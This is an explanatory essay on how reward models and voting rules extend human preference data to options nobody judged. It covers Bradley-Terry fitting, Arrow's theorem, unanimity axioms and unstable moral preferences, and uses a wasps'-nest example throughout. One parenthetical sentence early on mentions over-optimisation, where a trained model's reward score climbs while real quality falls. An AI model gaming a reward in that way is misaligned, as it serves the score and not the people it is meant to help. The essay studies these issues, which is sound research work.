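# Extending Aggregated Human Preferences to Options Nobody Has Judged

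## The problem of options nobody has judged

Many systems that rank things on people's behalf learn from a limited number of human comparisons, then rank things that nobody compared. For example, suppose three people read an AI system's replies to a question about getting rid of a wasps' nest in a garden shed. Reply A gives three practical steps and three safety warnings, reply B gives two of each, and reply C gives one of each. All three people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, which makes nine recorded answers. The system then writes reply D, with four steps and no warnings. None of the three people has seen D, but a model fitted to their nine answers still has to score it.

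An option is anything people can compare, such as a policy, a statement of opinion, the outcome of a moral dilemma or, in this example, a reply. The respondents are the people whose answers are on record (research papers usually call them voters or annotators), and a comparison is one respondent's choice between two options. D is a novel option, meaning that it appears in none of the comparisons. To relate D to A, B and C, a model needs a description that all four replies share. This description is made up of features, the numbers that describe an option to the model, which here are the counts of steps and warnings. A reward model is a function, fitted to comparisons, that turns an option's features into a single numerical score, whether or not anyone has seen the option.

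The word "reward" comes from the way AI developers use the score. They train a language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Novel options are therefore the ordinary case. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, developers collect the comparisons on one set of replies, and the training then produces a different set. (Push that training too far and over-optimisation sets in: the score keeps climbing while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.)

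### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which sports statisticians use to rate teams from match results. It is no relic. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat system in commercial use, describes Bradley-Terry reward models built on a 70-billion-parameter language model, whose scores guide the system's further training. Write r(x) for the score of option x. The assumption is that the chance of a respondent preferring x to y depends only on the difference between the two scores:

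P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

If x and y have equal scores, the chance is one half. It rises to about 73% if x scores one point more than y, and to about 88% if x scores two points more.

Fitting runs this formula backwards. The answers are known and the scores are not, so the developer looks for scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the logistic loss, which for each comparison is

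log(1 + e^−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

and which the developer adds up over the whole dataset. A model that puts the preferred option one point ahead pays a loss of 0.31 on that comparison. A model that puts it one point behind pays 1.31. Now suppose that four respondents compare the same pair and split three to one. With no other comparisons to accommodate, the total loss is smallest when the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1 points, because at that gap the formula yields exactly 75%. If all four agree, the loss has no lowest point: it goes on shrinking as the gap widens, and something other than the data has to stop it.

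Only the gaps between these scores carry information, because adding a constant to the scores of all the replies to a prompt doesn't change the loss, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*. The formula also doesn't distinguish wavering from disagreement. A probability of 75% might describe one person who wavers, or a population in which three quarters firmly hold one view and a quarter firmly hold the opposite. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, object that conflicting answers are usually treated as noise around a shared judgement, when they may reflect real differences in values. If the differences are real, fitting a reward model is also a way of settling them, much as an election is.

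### Fixed lists and open-ended ones

Social choice theory studies, mathematically, how individual preferences can become a collective decision. In its standard setting, every voter ranks a short list of candidates known beforehand, and an aggregation rule turns those rankings into one collective ranking or choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a rule as a mapping from one particular set of inputs to outputs, for a fixed group of people and a fixed decision, and not as a set of instructions that could be applied to other inputs. On this definition, the question of how majority rule would rank reply D, on which nobody has voted, has no answer.

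A fixed list of options causes problems in ordinary politics too. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, whose ballot offered only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. Voters could not choose anything in between, however popular it might have been. A follow-up with the same main title (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) treats every possible statement on a topic as a candidate, so the set of candidates may well be infinite. No ballot could list them all, so a procedure can at best take statements one at a time and estimate how much a given person would like each.

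People can judge far fewer options than a reward model must rank, even when each answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word). In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ranked about 85,500 tokens as possible answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those answers form about 3.7 billion pairs, while one of the preference datasets in the same work has roughly 77,000 comparisons across all questions. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, note that each respondent sees only a small part of the options and only a few respondents see each option, so the data contain no complete ballots. A reward model must also be able to score any possible response, whereas an election only has to produce a winner.

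The axioms of social choice theory, conditions one might want any collective ranking to meet, do carry over. The mildest is unanimity, which requires the collective ranking to put X above Y if every respondent prefers X to Y. Economists call this Pareto optimality. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), every standard voting method satisfies it when all the options are on the ballot. A reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons at once can violate it.

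Pairwise majority consistency is a stricter requirement. If the majority votes on each pair of options form a ranking, the collective ranking must match it. Ge and colleagues require this only when some setting of the model can produce that ranking, a condition that ordinary elections don't need.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each respondent's ranking is consistent. Suppose one respondent ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French philosopher who described it in 1785. Pairwise majority consistency imposes no requirement here, since there is no majority ranking to match. A reward model still orders the options, because it gives each one a numerical score, and any such order contradicts at least one of the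 majority preferences.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is harder to grasp and more disputed. It requires that the collective ranking of X against Y depend only on how people rank those two options, not on where they place a third option Z. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter places below it, breaks this condition. In the cycle just described, A, B and C each collect three points. Suppose the three respondents then change their minds only about B, so that their rankings become B, A, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A. Nobody has changed how they rank A against C, but C now leads A by three points to two.

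Independence compares two sets of preferences over the same list of options, though it is easily mistaken for a condition about adding or removing options. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who made the condition famous, illustrated it with a candidate who dies after the poll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) says this example apparently fails to illustrate the condition, since the voters' preferences presumably stay the same and only the set of available candidates changes. The distinction matters for new options because a rule could fully satisfy Arrow's condition without determining how an option added to the list should rank.

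Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, shows that these modest-looking conditions conflict. With three or more options, the only rules that return a proper ranking whatever the voters prefer, respect unanimity and satisfy independence are dictatorships, in which one particular person's strict preferences always prevail. Any other rule fails at least one of these conditions. Pairwise majority voting does not guarantee a ranking, as the cycle shows, and the Borda count violates independence.

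Leaving the list of options open probably does not avoid Arrow's theorem. Arrow considered only options and people that are already settled, so strictly the theorem does not cover procedures meant for future options. But according to the encyclopedia, if no good method exists for a single occasion with everything held fixed, then presumably none exists for repeated use with changing candidates. That seems right, though the theorem assumes that people might hold any preferences whatever. If something known in advance rules out many combinations of preferences, as when selfish people dividing a pie will not vote for smaller slices, there may be more room for a good method.

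### New options, new prompts, new people

Halpern and colleagues distinguish between generalizing to replies nobody has evaluated, to prompts nobody has tried, and to people nobody has asked. A reward model must do all three. In the shed example, scoring reply D requires generalizing to a new option. Scoring replies to a question about a gas leak would require generalizing to a new prompt or, outside AI, to a new situation. Using the three respondents' answers to serve a beekeeper, who may feel differently about wasps, would require generalizing to a new person.

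Surveying a random sample of the population is a well-tried way to account for people who were not asked. There is no equally ready remedy for options that were not judged, because the ones that will matter often do not exist yet, and a system trained on the reward model's scores will produce options shaped by those scores. New options are the main subject here, though they are not cleanly separate from new prompts. Dai and Fleisig treat a prompt and its reply together as one option, so every reply to a new prompt is a new option. The choice of respondents is discussed only where it affects how far a ranking extends beyond the options they saw.

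### Why the comparisons alone cannot decide

The nine answers about the wasps' nest are unanimous and free of contradictions, which is as good as such data get, but they do not determine where D belongs. For example, one reward model might score a reply by its steps, another by its warnings, and a third by the average of those two scores.

| Reply | Steps | Warnings | Score by steps | Score by warnings | Score by average |
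|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D (novel) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

All three models rank every compared pair the way the respondents did, and they have the same logistic loss, about 2.26 over the nine answers. Yet one model ranks D top, another ranks it bottom, and the third ranks it level with B. A thousand more respondents comparing A, B and C would not help, because steps and warnings always rise together in those replies. Only a comparison of replies in which steps and warnings vary separately could distinguish the models, and even that would not show how to weigh other untested features, such as tone or length.

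Statisticians call this underspecification, and it is common outside the study of preferences too. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that more data and larger models will not fix it by themselves, so building a robust model often takes knowledge or assumptions specific to the task. The assumption is easy to see in the table, since somebody chose what to count, but much harder to see in a neural network, where it is spread across the features, the form of the function and the model's state when training began.

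Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much a reward model's starting state matters. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of text used in pretraining. They then trained five reward models from each copy, making 25 for each task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on new comparisons like those in their training data. For the largest size, on a dataset of conversations with an assistant, accuracy averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new replies, they picked different ones more than half the time. Picking one reply out of 16 is a demanding test of agreement, and some of those disagreements must be near-ties. Others were larger, because reward models from other pretraining runs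 also gave the winning reply a markedly lower score than the model that had picked it.

Unlike a random seed, the starting model can favour particular values. Christian and colleagues report on two reward models that one developer trained with the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those built on Gemma favoured words for relationships and those built on Llama favoured words for individual achievement. One-word answers are an artificial probe, and few of the scored tokens can have appeared in a comparison, but no novel option has appeared in one either. The same difference appeared in the underlying language models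 before any preference training, and it reappeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points on identical data. The respondents' answers did not fully determine the scores of these words, which also depended on the text Google and Meta had used to train their models.

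## Deciding what a faithful extension would be

A developer has to rank reply D, which has four steps and no warnings, but the nine recorded answers don't determine its place. The developer might put it wherever the three respondents would if they saw it. But even if they would like D best at a glance, the developer might hesitate to rank it first, because they could change their minds on learning how dangerous wasp stings can be. The developer might also want guarantees that don't depend on guesses about D, such as that the model's ranking never contradicts a preference everyone shares. Prediction, reflection and axioms are separate standards of faithfulness, and they can conflict.

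### Predicting what people would say

The best argument for prediction is that anyone can check it by showing people the new option and asking them to judge it. The developer also doesn't need to have an opinion about wasps or warnings.

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) gives this standard a mathematical form. It assumes that there is a large, possibly infinite, set of issues, each with N possible outcomes, and that everyone in the population has a ranking of each issue's outcomes. Nobody could collect all those rankings, so the procedure works from a sample of individual-issue pairs. For each pair, a person and an issue are drawn at random, with important issues more likely to be drawn, and the person's ranking of that issue's outcomes is recorded. The procedure must then produce a collective ranking for every issue, including those that were never drawn. Juries, legislatures and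 the preference datasets used to train language models all fit this description.

The procedure must pick a combination of rankings from a limited set, which Qiu calls the candidate space. For a reward model, this set contains the rankings that some setting of its parameters can produce.

In the simplest version every issue has two outcomes, as when the issue is which of two replies is better. A candidate's population utility is the chance that its answer on a random issue matches a random person's answer. Its sample utility is the share of recorded answers that it matches. Qiu's bound gives a sample size at which the two are close:

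|S| ≥ (c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here |S| is the number of sampled pairs, c is an unspecified constant, and V is the VC dimension, explained below. With that many pairs, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that sample and population utility differ by no more than ε for every candidate at once. The bound must cover every candidate because the procedure picks the one that fits the sample best, and that candidate usually does better on the sample than in the population. When the bound holds, the candidate that matches the most recorded answers has a population utility within 2ε of the best candidate's.

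The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible the candidate space is. It is the size of the largest set of issues on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose a reward model scores replies by a weighted sum of the number of steps and the number of warnings, and the weights can be negative. In one comparison, one reply has an extra step, and in another, one reply has an extra warning. The model can produce all four patterns of answers by changing the signs of the weights. Now add a third comparison, in which one reply has both an extra step and an extra warning. No weights can favour each extra separately but oppose the two together, so the model can't produce that pattern. Any three comparisons have at least one pattern the model can't produce, so its VC dimension is 2. For a weighted sum of d features, the VC dimension is d.

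If ε and δ are both 0.05, c is 1 and the logarithms are natural, two features require about 5,300 answers. An embedding of 4,096 numbers, a plausible size for a language model, requires about 23 million. Bounds like this cover the worst case, and models often generalize from far fewer answers. The figures therefore illustrate how the requirement grows with the number of features, and a developer shouldn't use them to decide how many answers to collect.

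The more serious limit is that the bound applies only to new issues drawn in the same way as the old ones, so it gives no guarantee for options outside that distribution. If the only issues are the three pairs made from replies A, B and C, the models that score by steps, by warnings and by their average all have perfect population utility, wherever they rank D. (Strictly, Qiu requires every issue to have some chance of being drawn, so a comparison with D would not count as an issue.) The bound also gives little protection on rare issues. If comparisons with D made up one draw in a thousand, a candidate could get them all wrong and lose at most 0.001 of its utility.

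More data doesn't remove Arrow's problem either. For issues with three or more outcomes, Qiu restates the conditions of Arrow's theorem so that they need only hold with a probability that approaches 1 rapidly as the sample grows:

- Unanimity: if two available candidates differ only in how they order two outcomes of one issue, and everyone prefers the same outcome, the procedure does not return the candidate that puts the other one on top.
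- Independence: if people's views on an issue change but the split between two of its outcomes stays the same, the collective order of those two stays the same.
- Convergence: unless the population is split exactly evenly between two outcomes, the procedure settles on one order for them and doesn't vary from sample to sample.

A ban on dictators is unnecessary, because the procedure treats respondents as interchangeable. Under Qiu's weak impossibility theorem, no procedure meets all three conditions when the candidate space contains every possible combination of rankings. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks, with everyone in a block holding the same views. The blocks then act as the voters in Arrow's theorem, and the odd number prevents ties.

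Reward models can't produce every combination of rankings, so the strong theorem is closer to their situation. For two outcomes u and v of the same issue, Qiu calls the order "u above v" privileged if swapping the two, and changing nothing else, turns every available candidate that has v above u into another available candidate. Each privileged order can be drawn as an arrow from u to v. If the arrows for any issue form a loop through three or more outcomes, no procedure can meet the unanimity condition together with versions of the other two conditions that apply only to pairs with arrows in both directions.

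In Qiu's example, a jury ranks acquittal, community service and prison for each of three defendants. The jury thinks it unfair to punish a $5,000 burglary more harshly than a $50,000 one. It can therefore always give the smaller burglary a more lenient ranking but may not be able to give it a harsher one, so that defendant's arrows run one way and form no loop. The third defendant faces an unrelated fraud charge and could receive any ranking regardless of the others, so the arrows run both ways between every pair and the impossibility result applies again. Qiu shows that at least some candidate spaces without loops allow a procedure that meets every condition, but whether all of them do is an open question.

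Even unlimited answers, then, would not settle what it means to match respondents who disagree, because someone has to choose which condition to give up. More practically, coming close to the best available candidate helps little if all the candidates are poor. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study people who rate something on several criteria and then give it an overall score. They assume only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score. They prove that for some preferences of this kind, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each criterion can rank items about as badly as random guessing.

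Preferences aren't always additive. Someone might judge a reply by its number of steps or its number of warnings, whichever is smaller. That person would give all the recorded answers about A, B and C and rank D last. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 10 of 20 people interviewed about who should receive a donated kidney used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Ignoring such rules may do less harm in practice than the worst case suggests. Kitch and Shah replaced linear regression with a more flexible method on hotel ratings and cut the avoidable part of the error by as much as 69%, but they call the benefit modest compared with the noise in the ratings.

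### Rules for comparisons nobody made

A model can predict preferences very well on average and still make an indefensible choice. It might agree with people on 99% of comparisons but, in the remaining 1%, rank a dangerous reply above a safe one that everybody prefers. An axiom applies to each comparison separately, so a model can violate it however high its average accuracy is.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, argue that such guarantees should extend to unseen comparisons, since reward models judge replies beyond their training data. They assume that each voter scores an option by a weighted sum of its features. A voter's choice between two options then depends only on the direction of the difference between them, so unanimity can cover every possible direction, including those absent from the data. (They also prove that a linear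 reward model can meet this requirement under idealised conditions on the data.)

In the shed example, going from B to A adds one step and one warning. Going from A to a new reply E, which has five of each, is a change in the same direction, adding two steps and two warnings. If the respondents score replies by weighted sums, all three must prefer E to A, and a faithful model must agree. Going from A to D adds one step and removes three warnings. The respondents' answers don't show which of these two replies any of them would prefer, so unanimity can't determine how a faithful model should rank them.

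The main weakness of the axiomatic standard is that unanimity applies only once somebody has established what everyone would prefer, which for an unseen pair takes a prediction or an assumption. The assumption of weighted sums is strong, since real people might well find ten instructions about a wasps' nest tiresome and prefer A to E.

Unanimity may also be impossible to satisfy. In Qiu's example, everyone says yes on one issue and no on another, but every available candidate gives the same answer to both. A reward model that measured only length would have the same problem if everyone liked extra steps and disliked extra jokes, because both add length. Qiu therefore requires unanimity to be respected only between available candidates that differ in a single respect, much as Ge and colleagues require a majority ranking only when the model can produce it.

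Unanimity also becomes rarer as the group grows. If each respondent independently had a 99% chance of preferring the safer of two replies, 100 respondents would all agree 37% of the time, and 1,000 almost never would. Hollender and Kraiczy accept this and think the axiom is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With a large public, a requirement that applied to very large majorities would have more effect, but it would need a threshold, which the axiom does not provide.

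### What people would say on reflection

People may not stand by an answer they gave in a few seconds. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed an early and ambitious alternative to relying on such answers. He argued that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, but only where their wishes would then converge.

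How people make hard choices gives some support to a modest form of the idea. In the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 4 of the 20 participants changed an opinion they had expressed earlier in the interview. Six were unsure of some judgements, and some noted that more information about a patient might change their decision. It would be odd to call a model faithful to those four because it reproduced the opinions they had abandoned.

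But nobody can observe the reflective view directly, so somebody has to decide which changes of mind count as reflection. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, want models to follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from more exposure and thought, and to ignore the effects of tiredness or wandering attention. They asked people to choose between kidney patients in several sessions, and many participants came to rely on fewer of the facts about each patient. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taking a short cut. Their choices would look the same either way, but a developer should trust the later answers in the first case and the earlier answers in the second.

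Whichever standard a developer adopts, they will probably have to rely mostly on prediction. Applying unanimity to an unseen pair means predicting what each person would prefer, and appealing to reflection means predicting what people would answer if they were better informed, which they may never be. Both standards can still improve on plain prediction. Unanimity can rule out some errors that an average would hide, and reflection can give developers a reason to inform people before asking them.

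### What recorded votes settle without features

Every prediction so far has relied on features. Without them, recorded votes determine surprisingly little. Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues posed the problem in *Possible Winners when New Candidates Are Added* (2010) and treated it at greater length in *New Candidates Welcome!* (2011). Voters rank a list of options, and then new ones turn up, as when people are choosing a meeting time by email and another slot becomes free. Nothing is known about how the voters would rank the new options, but adding them doesn't change anyone's order of the old ones. An old option is a possible winner if some way of inserting the new options into the rankings makes it win or tie.

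A new option can always win, whatever the existing votes are, because everyone might rank it first. Everyone might also rank it last, so the votes do not narrow down where it would place.

The existing votes do put some limits on which old options can win after new ones arrive. Take an election with 13 voters in which the option with the most first places wins. Option a has six first places, b has four and c has three. If one new option arrives and two of a's supporters prefer it, a and b tie on four. But c can't catch up, because the new option would have to take at least three voters from a and one from b, which would give it at least four votes to c's three. If two new options arrive, they can take two of those four voters each, and a, b and c all tie on three.

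The Borda count produces stranger results. Suppose three people rank four options b, a, c, d, and a fourth person ranks them d, a, c, b, so b wins with nine points. A new option helps an old one most if every voter ranks it directly below the old one. The old option then gains a point from each voter, while the options below it on that voter's ballot gain nothing.

| Option | Original points | One new option, directly below a | Six new options, directly below d |
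|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 12 | 26 |
| b | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 22 |
| d | 3 | 4 | 27 |
| Best new option | – | 8 | 23 |

If one new option is added, a can tie with b. If six are added, d can move from last place to a tie for first, even though nobody has changed their mind about the original four. But c, which started ahead of d, can never win.

This happens because each new option placed directly below x lets x gain one point on a rival z from every voter who prefers x to z. So x can catch z if the number of new options times the number of those voters is at least z's lead. In this election, only preferences that all four voters share will hold however many options are added. Option d trails b by six points and one voter prefers d to b, so d needs six new options to catch up. Option c trails a by only four points, but all four voters prefer a to c, so c never gains on a.

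Guaranteed winners are rare. Chevaleyre and colleagues describe one case where each voter approves a fixed number of top-ranked options. If voters approve their top five and two new options arrive, an option that everyone had in their top three is certain to win or tie. Even finding the possible winners can be hard. A computer can do it quickly under the Borda count, but if voters approve three or more options and three or more new ones arrive, the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large family of difficult search problems. Xia, Lang and Monnot show the same for several other voting rules in *Possible Winners When New Alternatives Join*.

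### When there is no settled preference

Every standard so far assumes that respondents already have a preference to be faithful to. Psychologists who study constructed preferences doubt this, at least for unfamiliar things. They argue that people often form a preference only when asked, using whatever is at hand.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, report six experiments on how people value ordinary products and simple experiences. An arbitrary number, in some cases derived from the participant's social security number, strongly influenced the first valuation. Later valuations were consistent with the first and varied sensibly with quantity and quality, so they looked like the product of stable preferences. Suppose a reward model is tested by hiding some of a person's answers and predicting them from the rest. The model could pass easily, because the answers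 are consistent with one another, and still describe a preference that a different starting number would have changed.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested stability directly by asking people the same questions again. Participants saw pairs of fictional patients and said which should get the only available kidney. They had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each. Six pairs came back in every session, with the patients and the facts about them reordered so that people would be less likely to notice the repetition. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in a second.

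When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, individuals hardly ever changed their answers. In the larger study, they made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on these pairs, compared with 85.8% to 87.9% on the three pairs that divided people. In one of the divisive pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and looked after an elderly dependant. The second patient was obese, would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no elderly dependants. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs.

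The inconsistency doesn't seem to come from carelessness. On the divisive pairs, people took an average of 11 to 14 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice, compared with 9 to 10 seconds over answers that matched it. They were least consistent when a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their own answers gave the two patients similar scores.

The effect on unseen options is larger than those percentages suggest. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and applied it to all 5.76 million possible pairs in the larger study, nearly all of which nobody had judged. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. A person's model from another day was therefore only somewhat better than a stranger's at reproducing their extended preferences. Some of the disagreement between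 models of the same person comes from fitting them to so few answers, since even simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly produced models that agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. Agreement for real participants was still nine percentage points lower than that.

Keswani and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found much the same with a larger group. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three sessions. On average, these participants changed their answer to a repeated question between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models of individual participants made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, error also tended to grow with the number of questions between the training data and a new answer. The sessions were only days apart, but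 developers may use a reward model for much longer.

One reply is that people can waver between two similar options and still have a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two patients can pick either one and still be following a stable rule. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this, since it represents choosing one patient 86% of the time as a gap of about 1.8 points between the patients' scores. This reply accounts for much of what Boerstler and colleagues observed, though they point out that the patients are not indifferent to who is chosen. Close calls are also the most informative comparisons for finding where a person's preference switches, so the answers most useful to a model are the least reliable.

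Combining many people's answers helps when their changes of mind are independent, since random lapses tend to cancel out. It helps less on divisive questions. In the pair above, the underweight patient with the elderly dependant won 52.9% of all choices, which is a narrow lead given that individuals departed from their usual choice almost one time in seven. Combining answers also would not remove a shared influence, such as wording that nudged everyone in the same direction.

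*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes a more direct remedy: asking people repeatedly over time, so that their answers are more likely to reflect deeply held views. The paper is also about kidneys, where the stakes may justify the expense. Repetition can expose passing moods, but it is less clear that it uncovers a preference that was there all along, because Ariely and colleagues found that experience with a product did not make valuations less arbitrary. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three further studies in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, which found cases where people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample.

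Boerstler and colleagues suggest that a single round of questions may be enough for clear-cut choices, and their near-unanimous pairs support this. When a choice is close or unfamiliar, a single answer is weak evidence of what a person would say next week, and a fresh vote on a novel option will vary in the same way. If a person made the same choice 86% of the time, a model that always predicted that choice would be right only 86% of the time. To do better, it would need information about what changes the person's answer from one day to the next.

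## Describing options so that preferences carry over

Respondents' answers concern only the options they saw. A model extends those answers by giving similar scores to options with similar features, so the choice of features strongly affects how it scores a new option. If a developer describes the replies about the wasps' nest by counting steps and warnings separately, reply D (four steps, no warnings) is unlike anything the respondents saw. If the developer records only the total number of items, D is identical to reply B (two steps, two warnings), and the model has to score them equally.

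### What linear preferences settle

Suppose a respondent scores options by a weighted sum of their features. Let w be the list of weights and d the change in features from one option to another. The respondent prefers the second option when

w · d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … > 0

In the shed example, d₁ is the change in steps and d₂ the change in warnings. A respondent who prefers a reply with one extra step accepts the change (1, 0), so w₁ is positive. If they also prefer an extra warning, they accept (0, 1), and w₂ is positive too. They must then accept (2, 1), two extra steps and one extra warning, because 2w₁ + w₂ is positive whenever both weights are. A developer can infer this preference without showing them two replies that differ by that amount.

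Two respondents who gave the same two answers could still disagree about the change (2, −1), which adds two steps and removes a warning. One with weights of 1 and 1 would accept it, since it is worth 1 point to them, while one with weights of 1 and 3 would reject it, since it is worth −1 point to them.

More generally, a respondent who accepts the changes d₁, d₂, …, dₖ must accept every change of the form

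a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

where none of the multipliers a₁, …, aₖ is negative and at least one is positive. These changes form a cone, a wedge that spreads out from the origin. The respondent must also reject every change in the opposite cone. For any change outside both cones, some weights fit all the recorded answers and accept it, while others fit equally well and reject it. (This follows from Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities.) So if preferences really are linear and the answers contain no mistakes, the two cones contain exactly the comparisons that the answers settle.

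The original comparisons of A, B and C all point in the direction (1, 1), so their cone is a single ray from the origin. Adding the answers about one extra step and one extra warning widens the cone to a quarter of the plane. That still doesn't settle D's place, because neither the change from A to D, (1, −3), nor its reverse lies in the cone.

The developer might next ask whether the respondent would give up one warning to gain one step. If the respondent refuses, they prefer the opposite change, (−1, 1). They must then prefer A to D, because going from D to A is (−1, 3), which is (−1, 1) plus two extra warnings. If the respondent agrees, their answer doesn't settle whether they prefer A or D. A would score one point higher than D with weights of 2 per step and 1 per warning, but one point lower if the weight per step were 4.

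The cones cover a smaller share of possible directions as the number of features grows. With two features, a respondent who accepts an increase in each has settled half of all directions. With ten features, ten such answers settle only about 0.2%, and the share halves with each further feature. Real options don't differ in random directions, so the answers settle a larger share of comparisons in practice. But an embedding may contain thousands of numbers, and a model that uses one can't deduce most comparisons from the answers and has to fill them in some other way.

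The cones also depend on linearity. A respondent might swap a fifth warning for another step but refuse to give up the only warning. Kitch and Shah make the weaker assumption that more of a good feature never hurts. This still rules out preferring A to a reply with more steps and more warnings, but a trade-off accepted for one reply may not hold for another. Their method fits a flexible function that meets this assumption, with a penalty for departing from linearity. It sets the size of the penalty by testing predictions on ratings held back from the fitting. This seems a sensible compromise, but the held-back ratings cover the same sort of items, so they may not show how trade-offs change for unfamiliar ones.

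Developers can also keep the weighted sum and change the features. For instance, if a respondent judges replies by the smaller of the two counts, adding that smaller count as a third feature makes the respondent's preferences linear. A neural network does something similar when it learns an embedding that suits a simple final scoring step, but its features are much harder to inspect.

### Weights that the answers don't determine

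Suppose replies A, B and C all have the same formal tone. Tone then contributes nothing to the differences between them, so the model fits the answers equally well whether its weight on tone is 5, 0 or −5. Statisticians call such a weight unidentified. The separate weights on steps and warnings are also unidentified, because the two always rise together in these replies and we can estimate only the sum of their weights from the answers.

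The respondents' judgments fit more than one set of weights, and regularisation often determines which set the model uses. Regularisation is a penalty that discourages extreme models and is commonly proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A weight on tone would increase this penalty without improving the fit, so it goes to zero, and the model will ignore tone even if a new reply is rude. For steps and warnings, the penalty favours equal weights, which gives D the same score as B.

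That tie depends on the units. Suppose each warning is 20 words long and the developer measures warnings in tens of words. The change from B to A is now (1, 2), and the penalty makes the two weights proportional to 1 and 2. A whole warning is therefore worth four times as much as a step. D scores 4 and C scores 5, so D falls to last place, although the replies and the respondents' answers haven't changed.

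Limits on the weights can even override an answer that a respondent did give. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case with one respondent and three options. In an illustrative version, the options are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1), and the respondent's weights are 0.5 and 1, so the respondent prefers a to c and c to b. A Bradley-Terry model whose squared weights must add up to 1 fits these preferences best with weights of roughly 1 and 0.06, which put c below b. Other permitted weights would rank all three options correctly, but a is much farther from b and c than they are from each other, so widening a's lead over both reduces the total loss more than ranking b and c correctly.

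Most reward models start from a pretrained language model, whose weights can also determine preferences that the answers leave open. In a linear model with fixed features, each step of ordinary gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weights along the differences between compared options. Training therefore never changes any part of the starting weights at right angles to all those differences. For example, if two models start with weights of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and training on the nine answers adds 1.5 to every weight, they end with weights of (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5).

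| Reply | Started at (1, −1), now (2.5, 0.5) | Started at (−1, 1), now (0.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D (novel) | 10 | 2 |

The models agree exactly on every reply the respondents saw, but one ranks D first and the other ranks it last because of a difference from before training. Training a whole neural network usually changes the features too, so the argument isn't exact in that case, but experiments on real reward models show a similar effect.

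### Values left over from pretraining

Christian and colleagues measured the contrast between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models described earlier using 54 versions of a question, half about the greatest thing ever and half about the worst. The models scored 263 words that experts had classified as concerning either relationships ("communion") or individual goals ("agency"). Gemma-based models favoured the communion words, while Llama-based models favoured the agency words.

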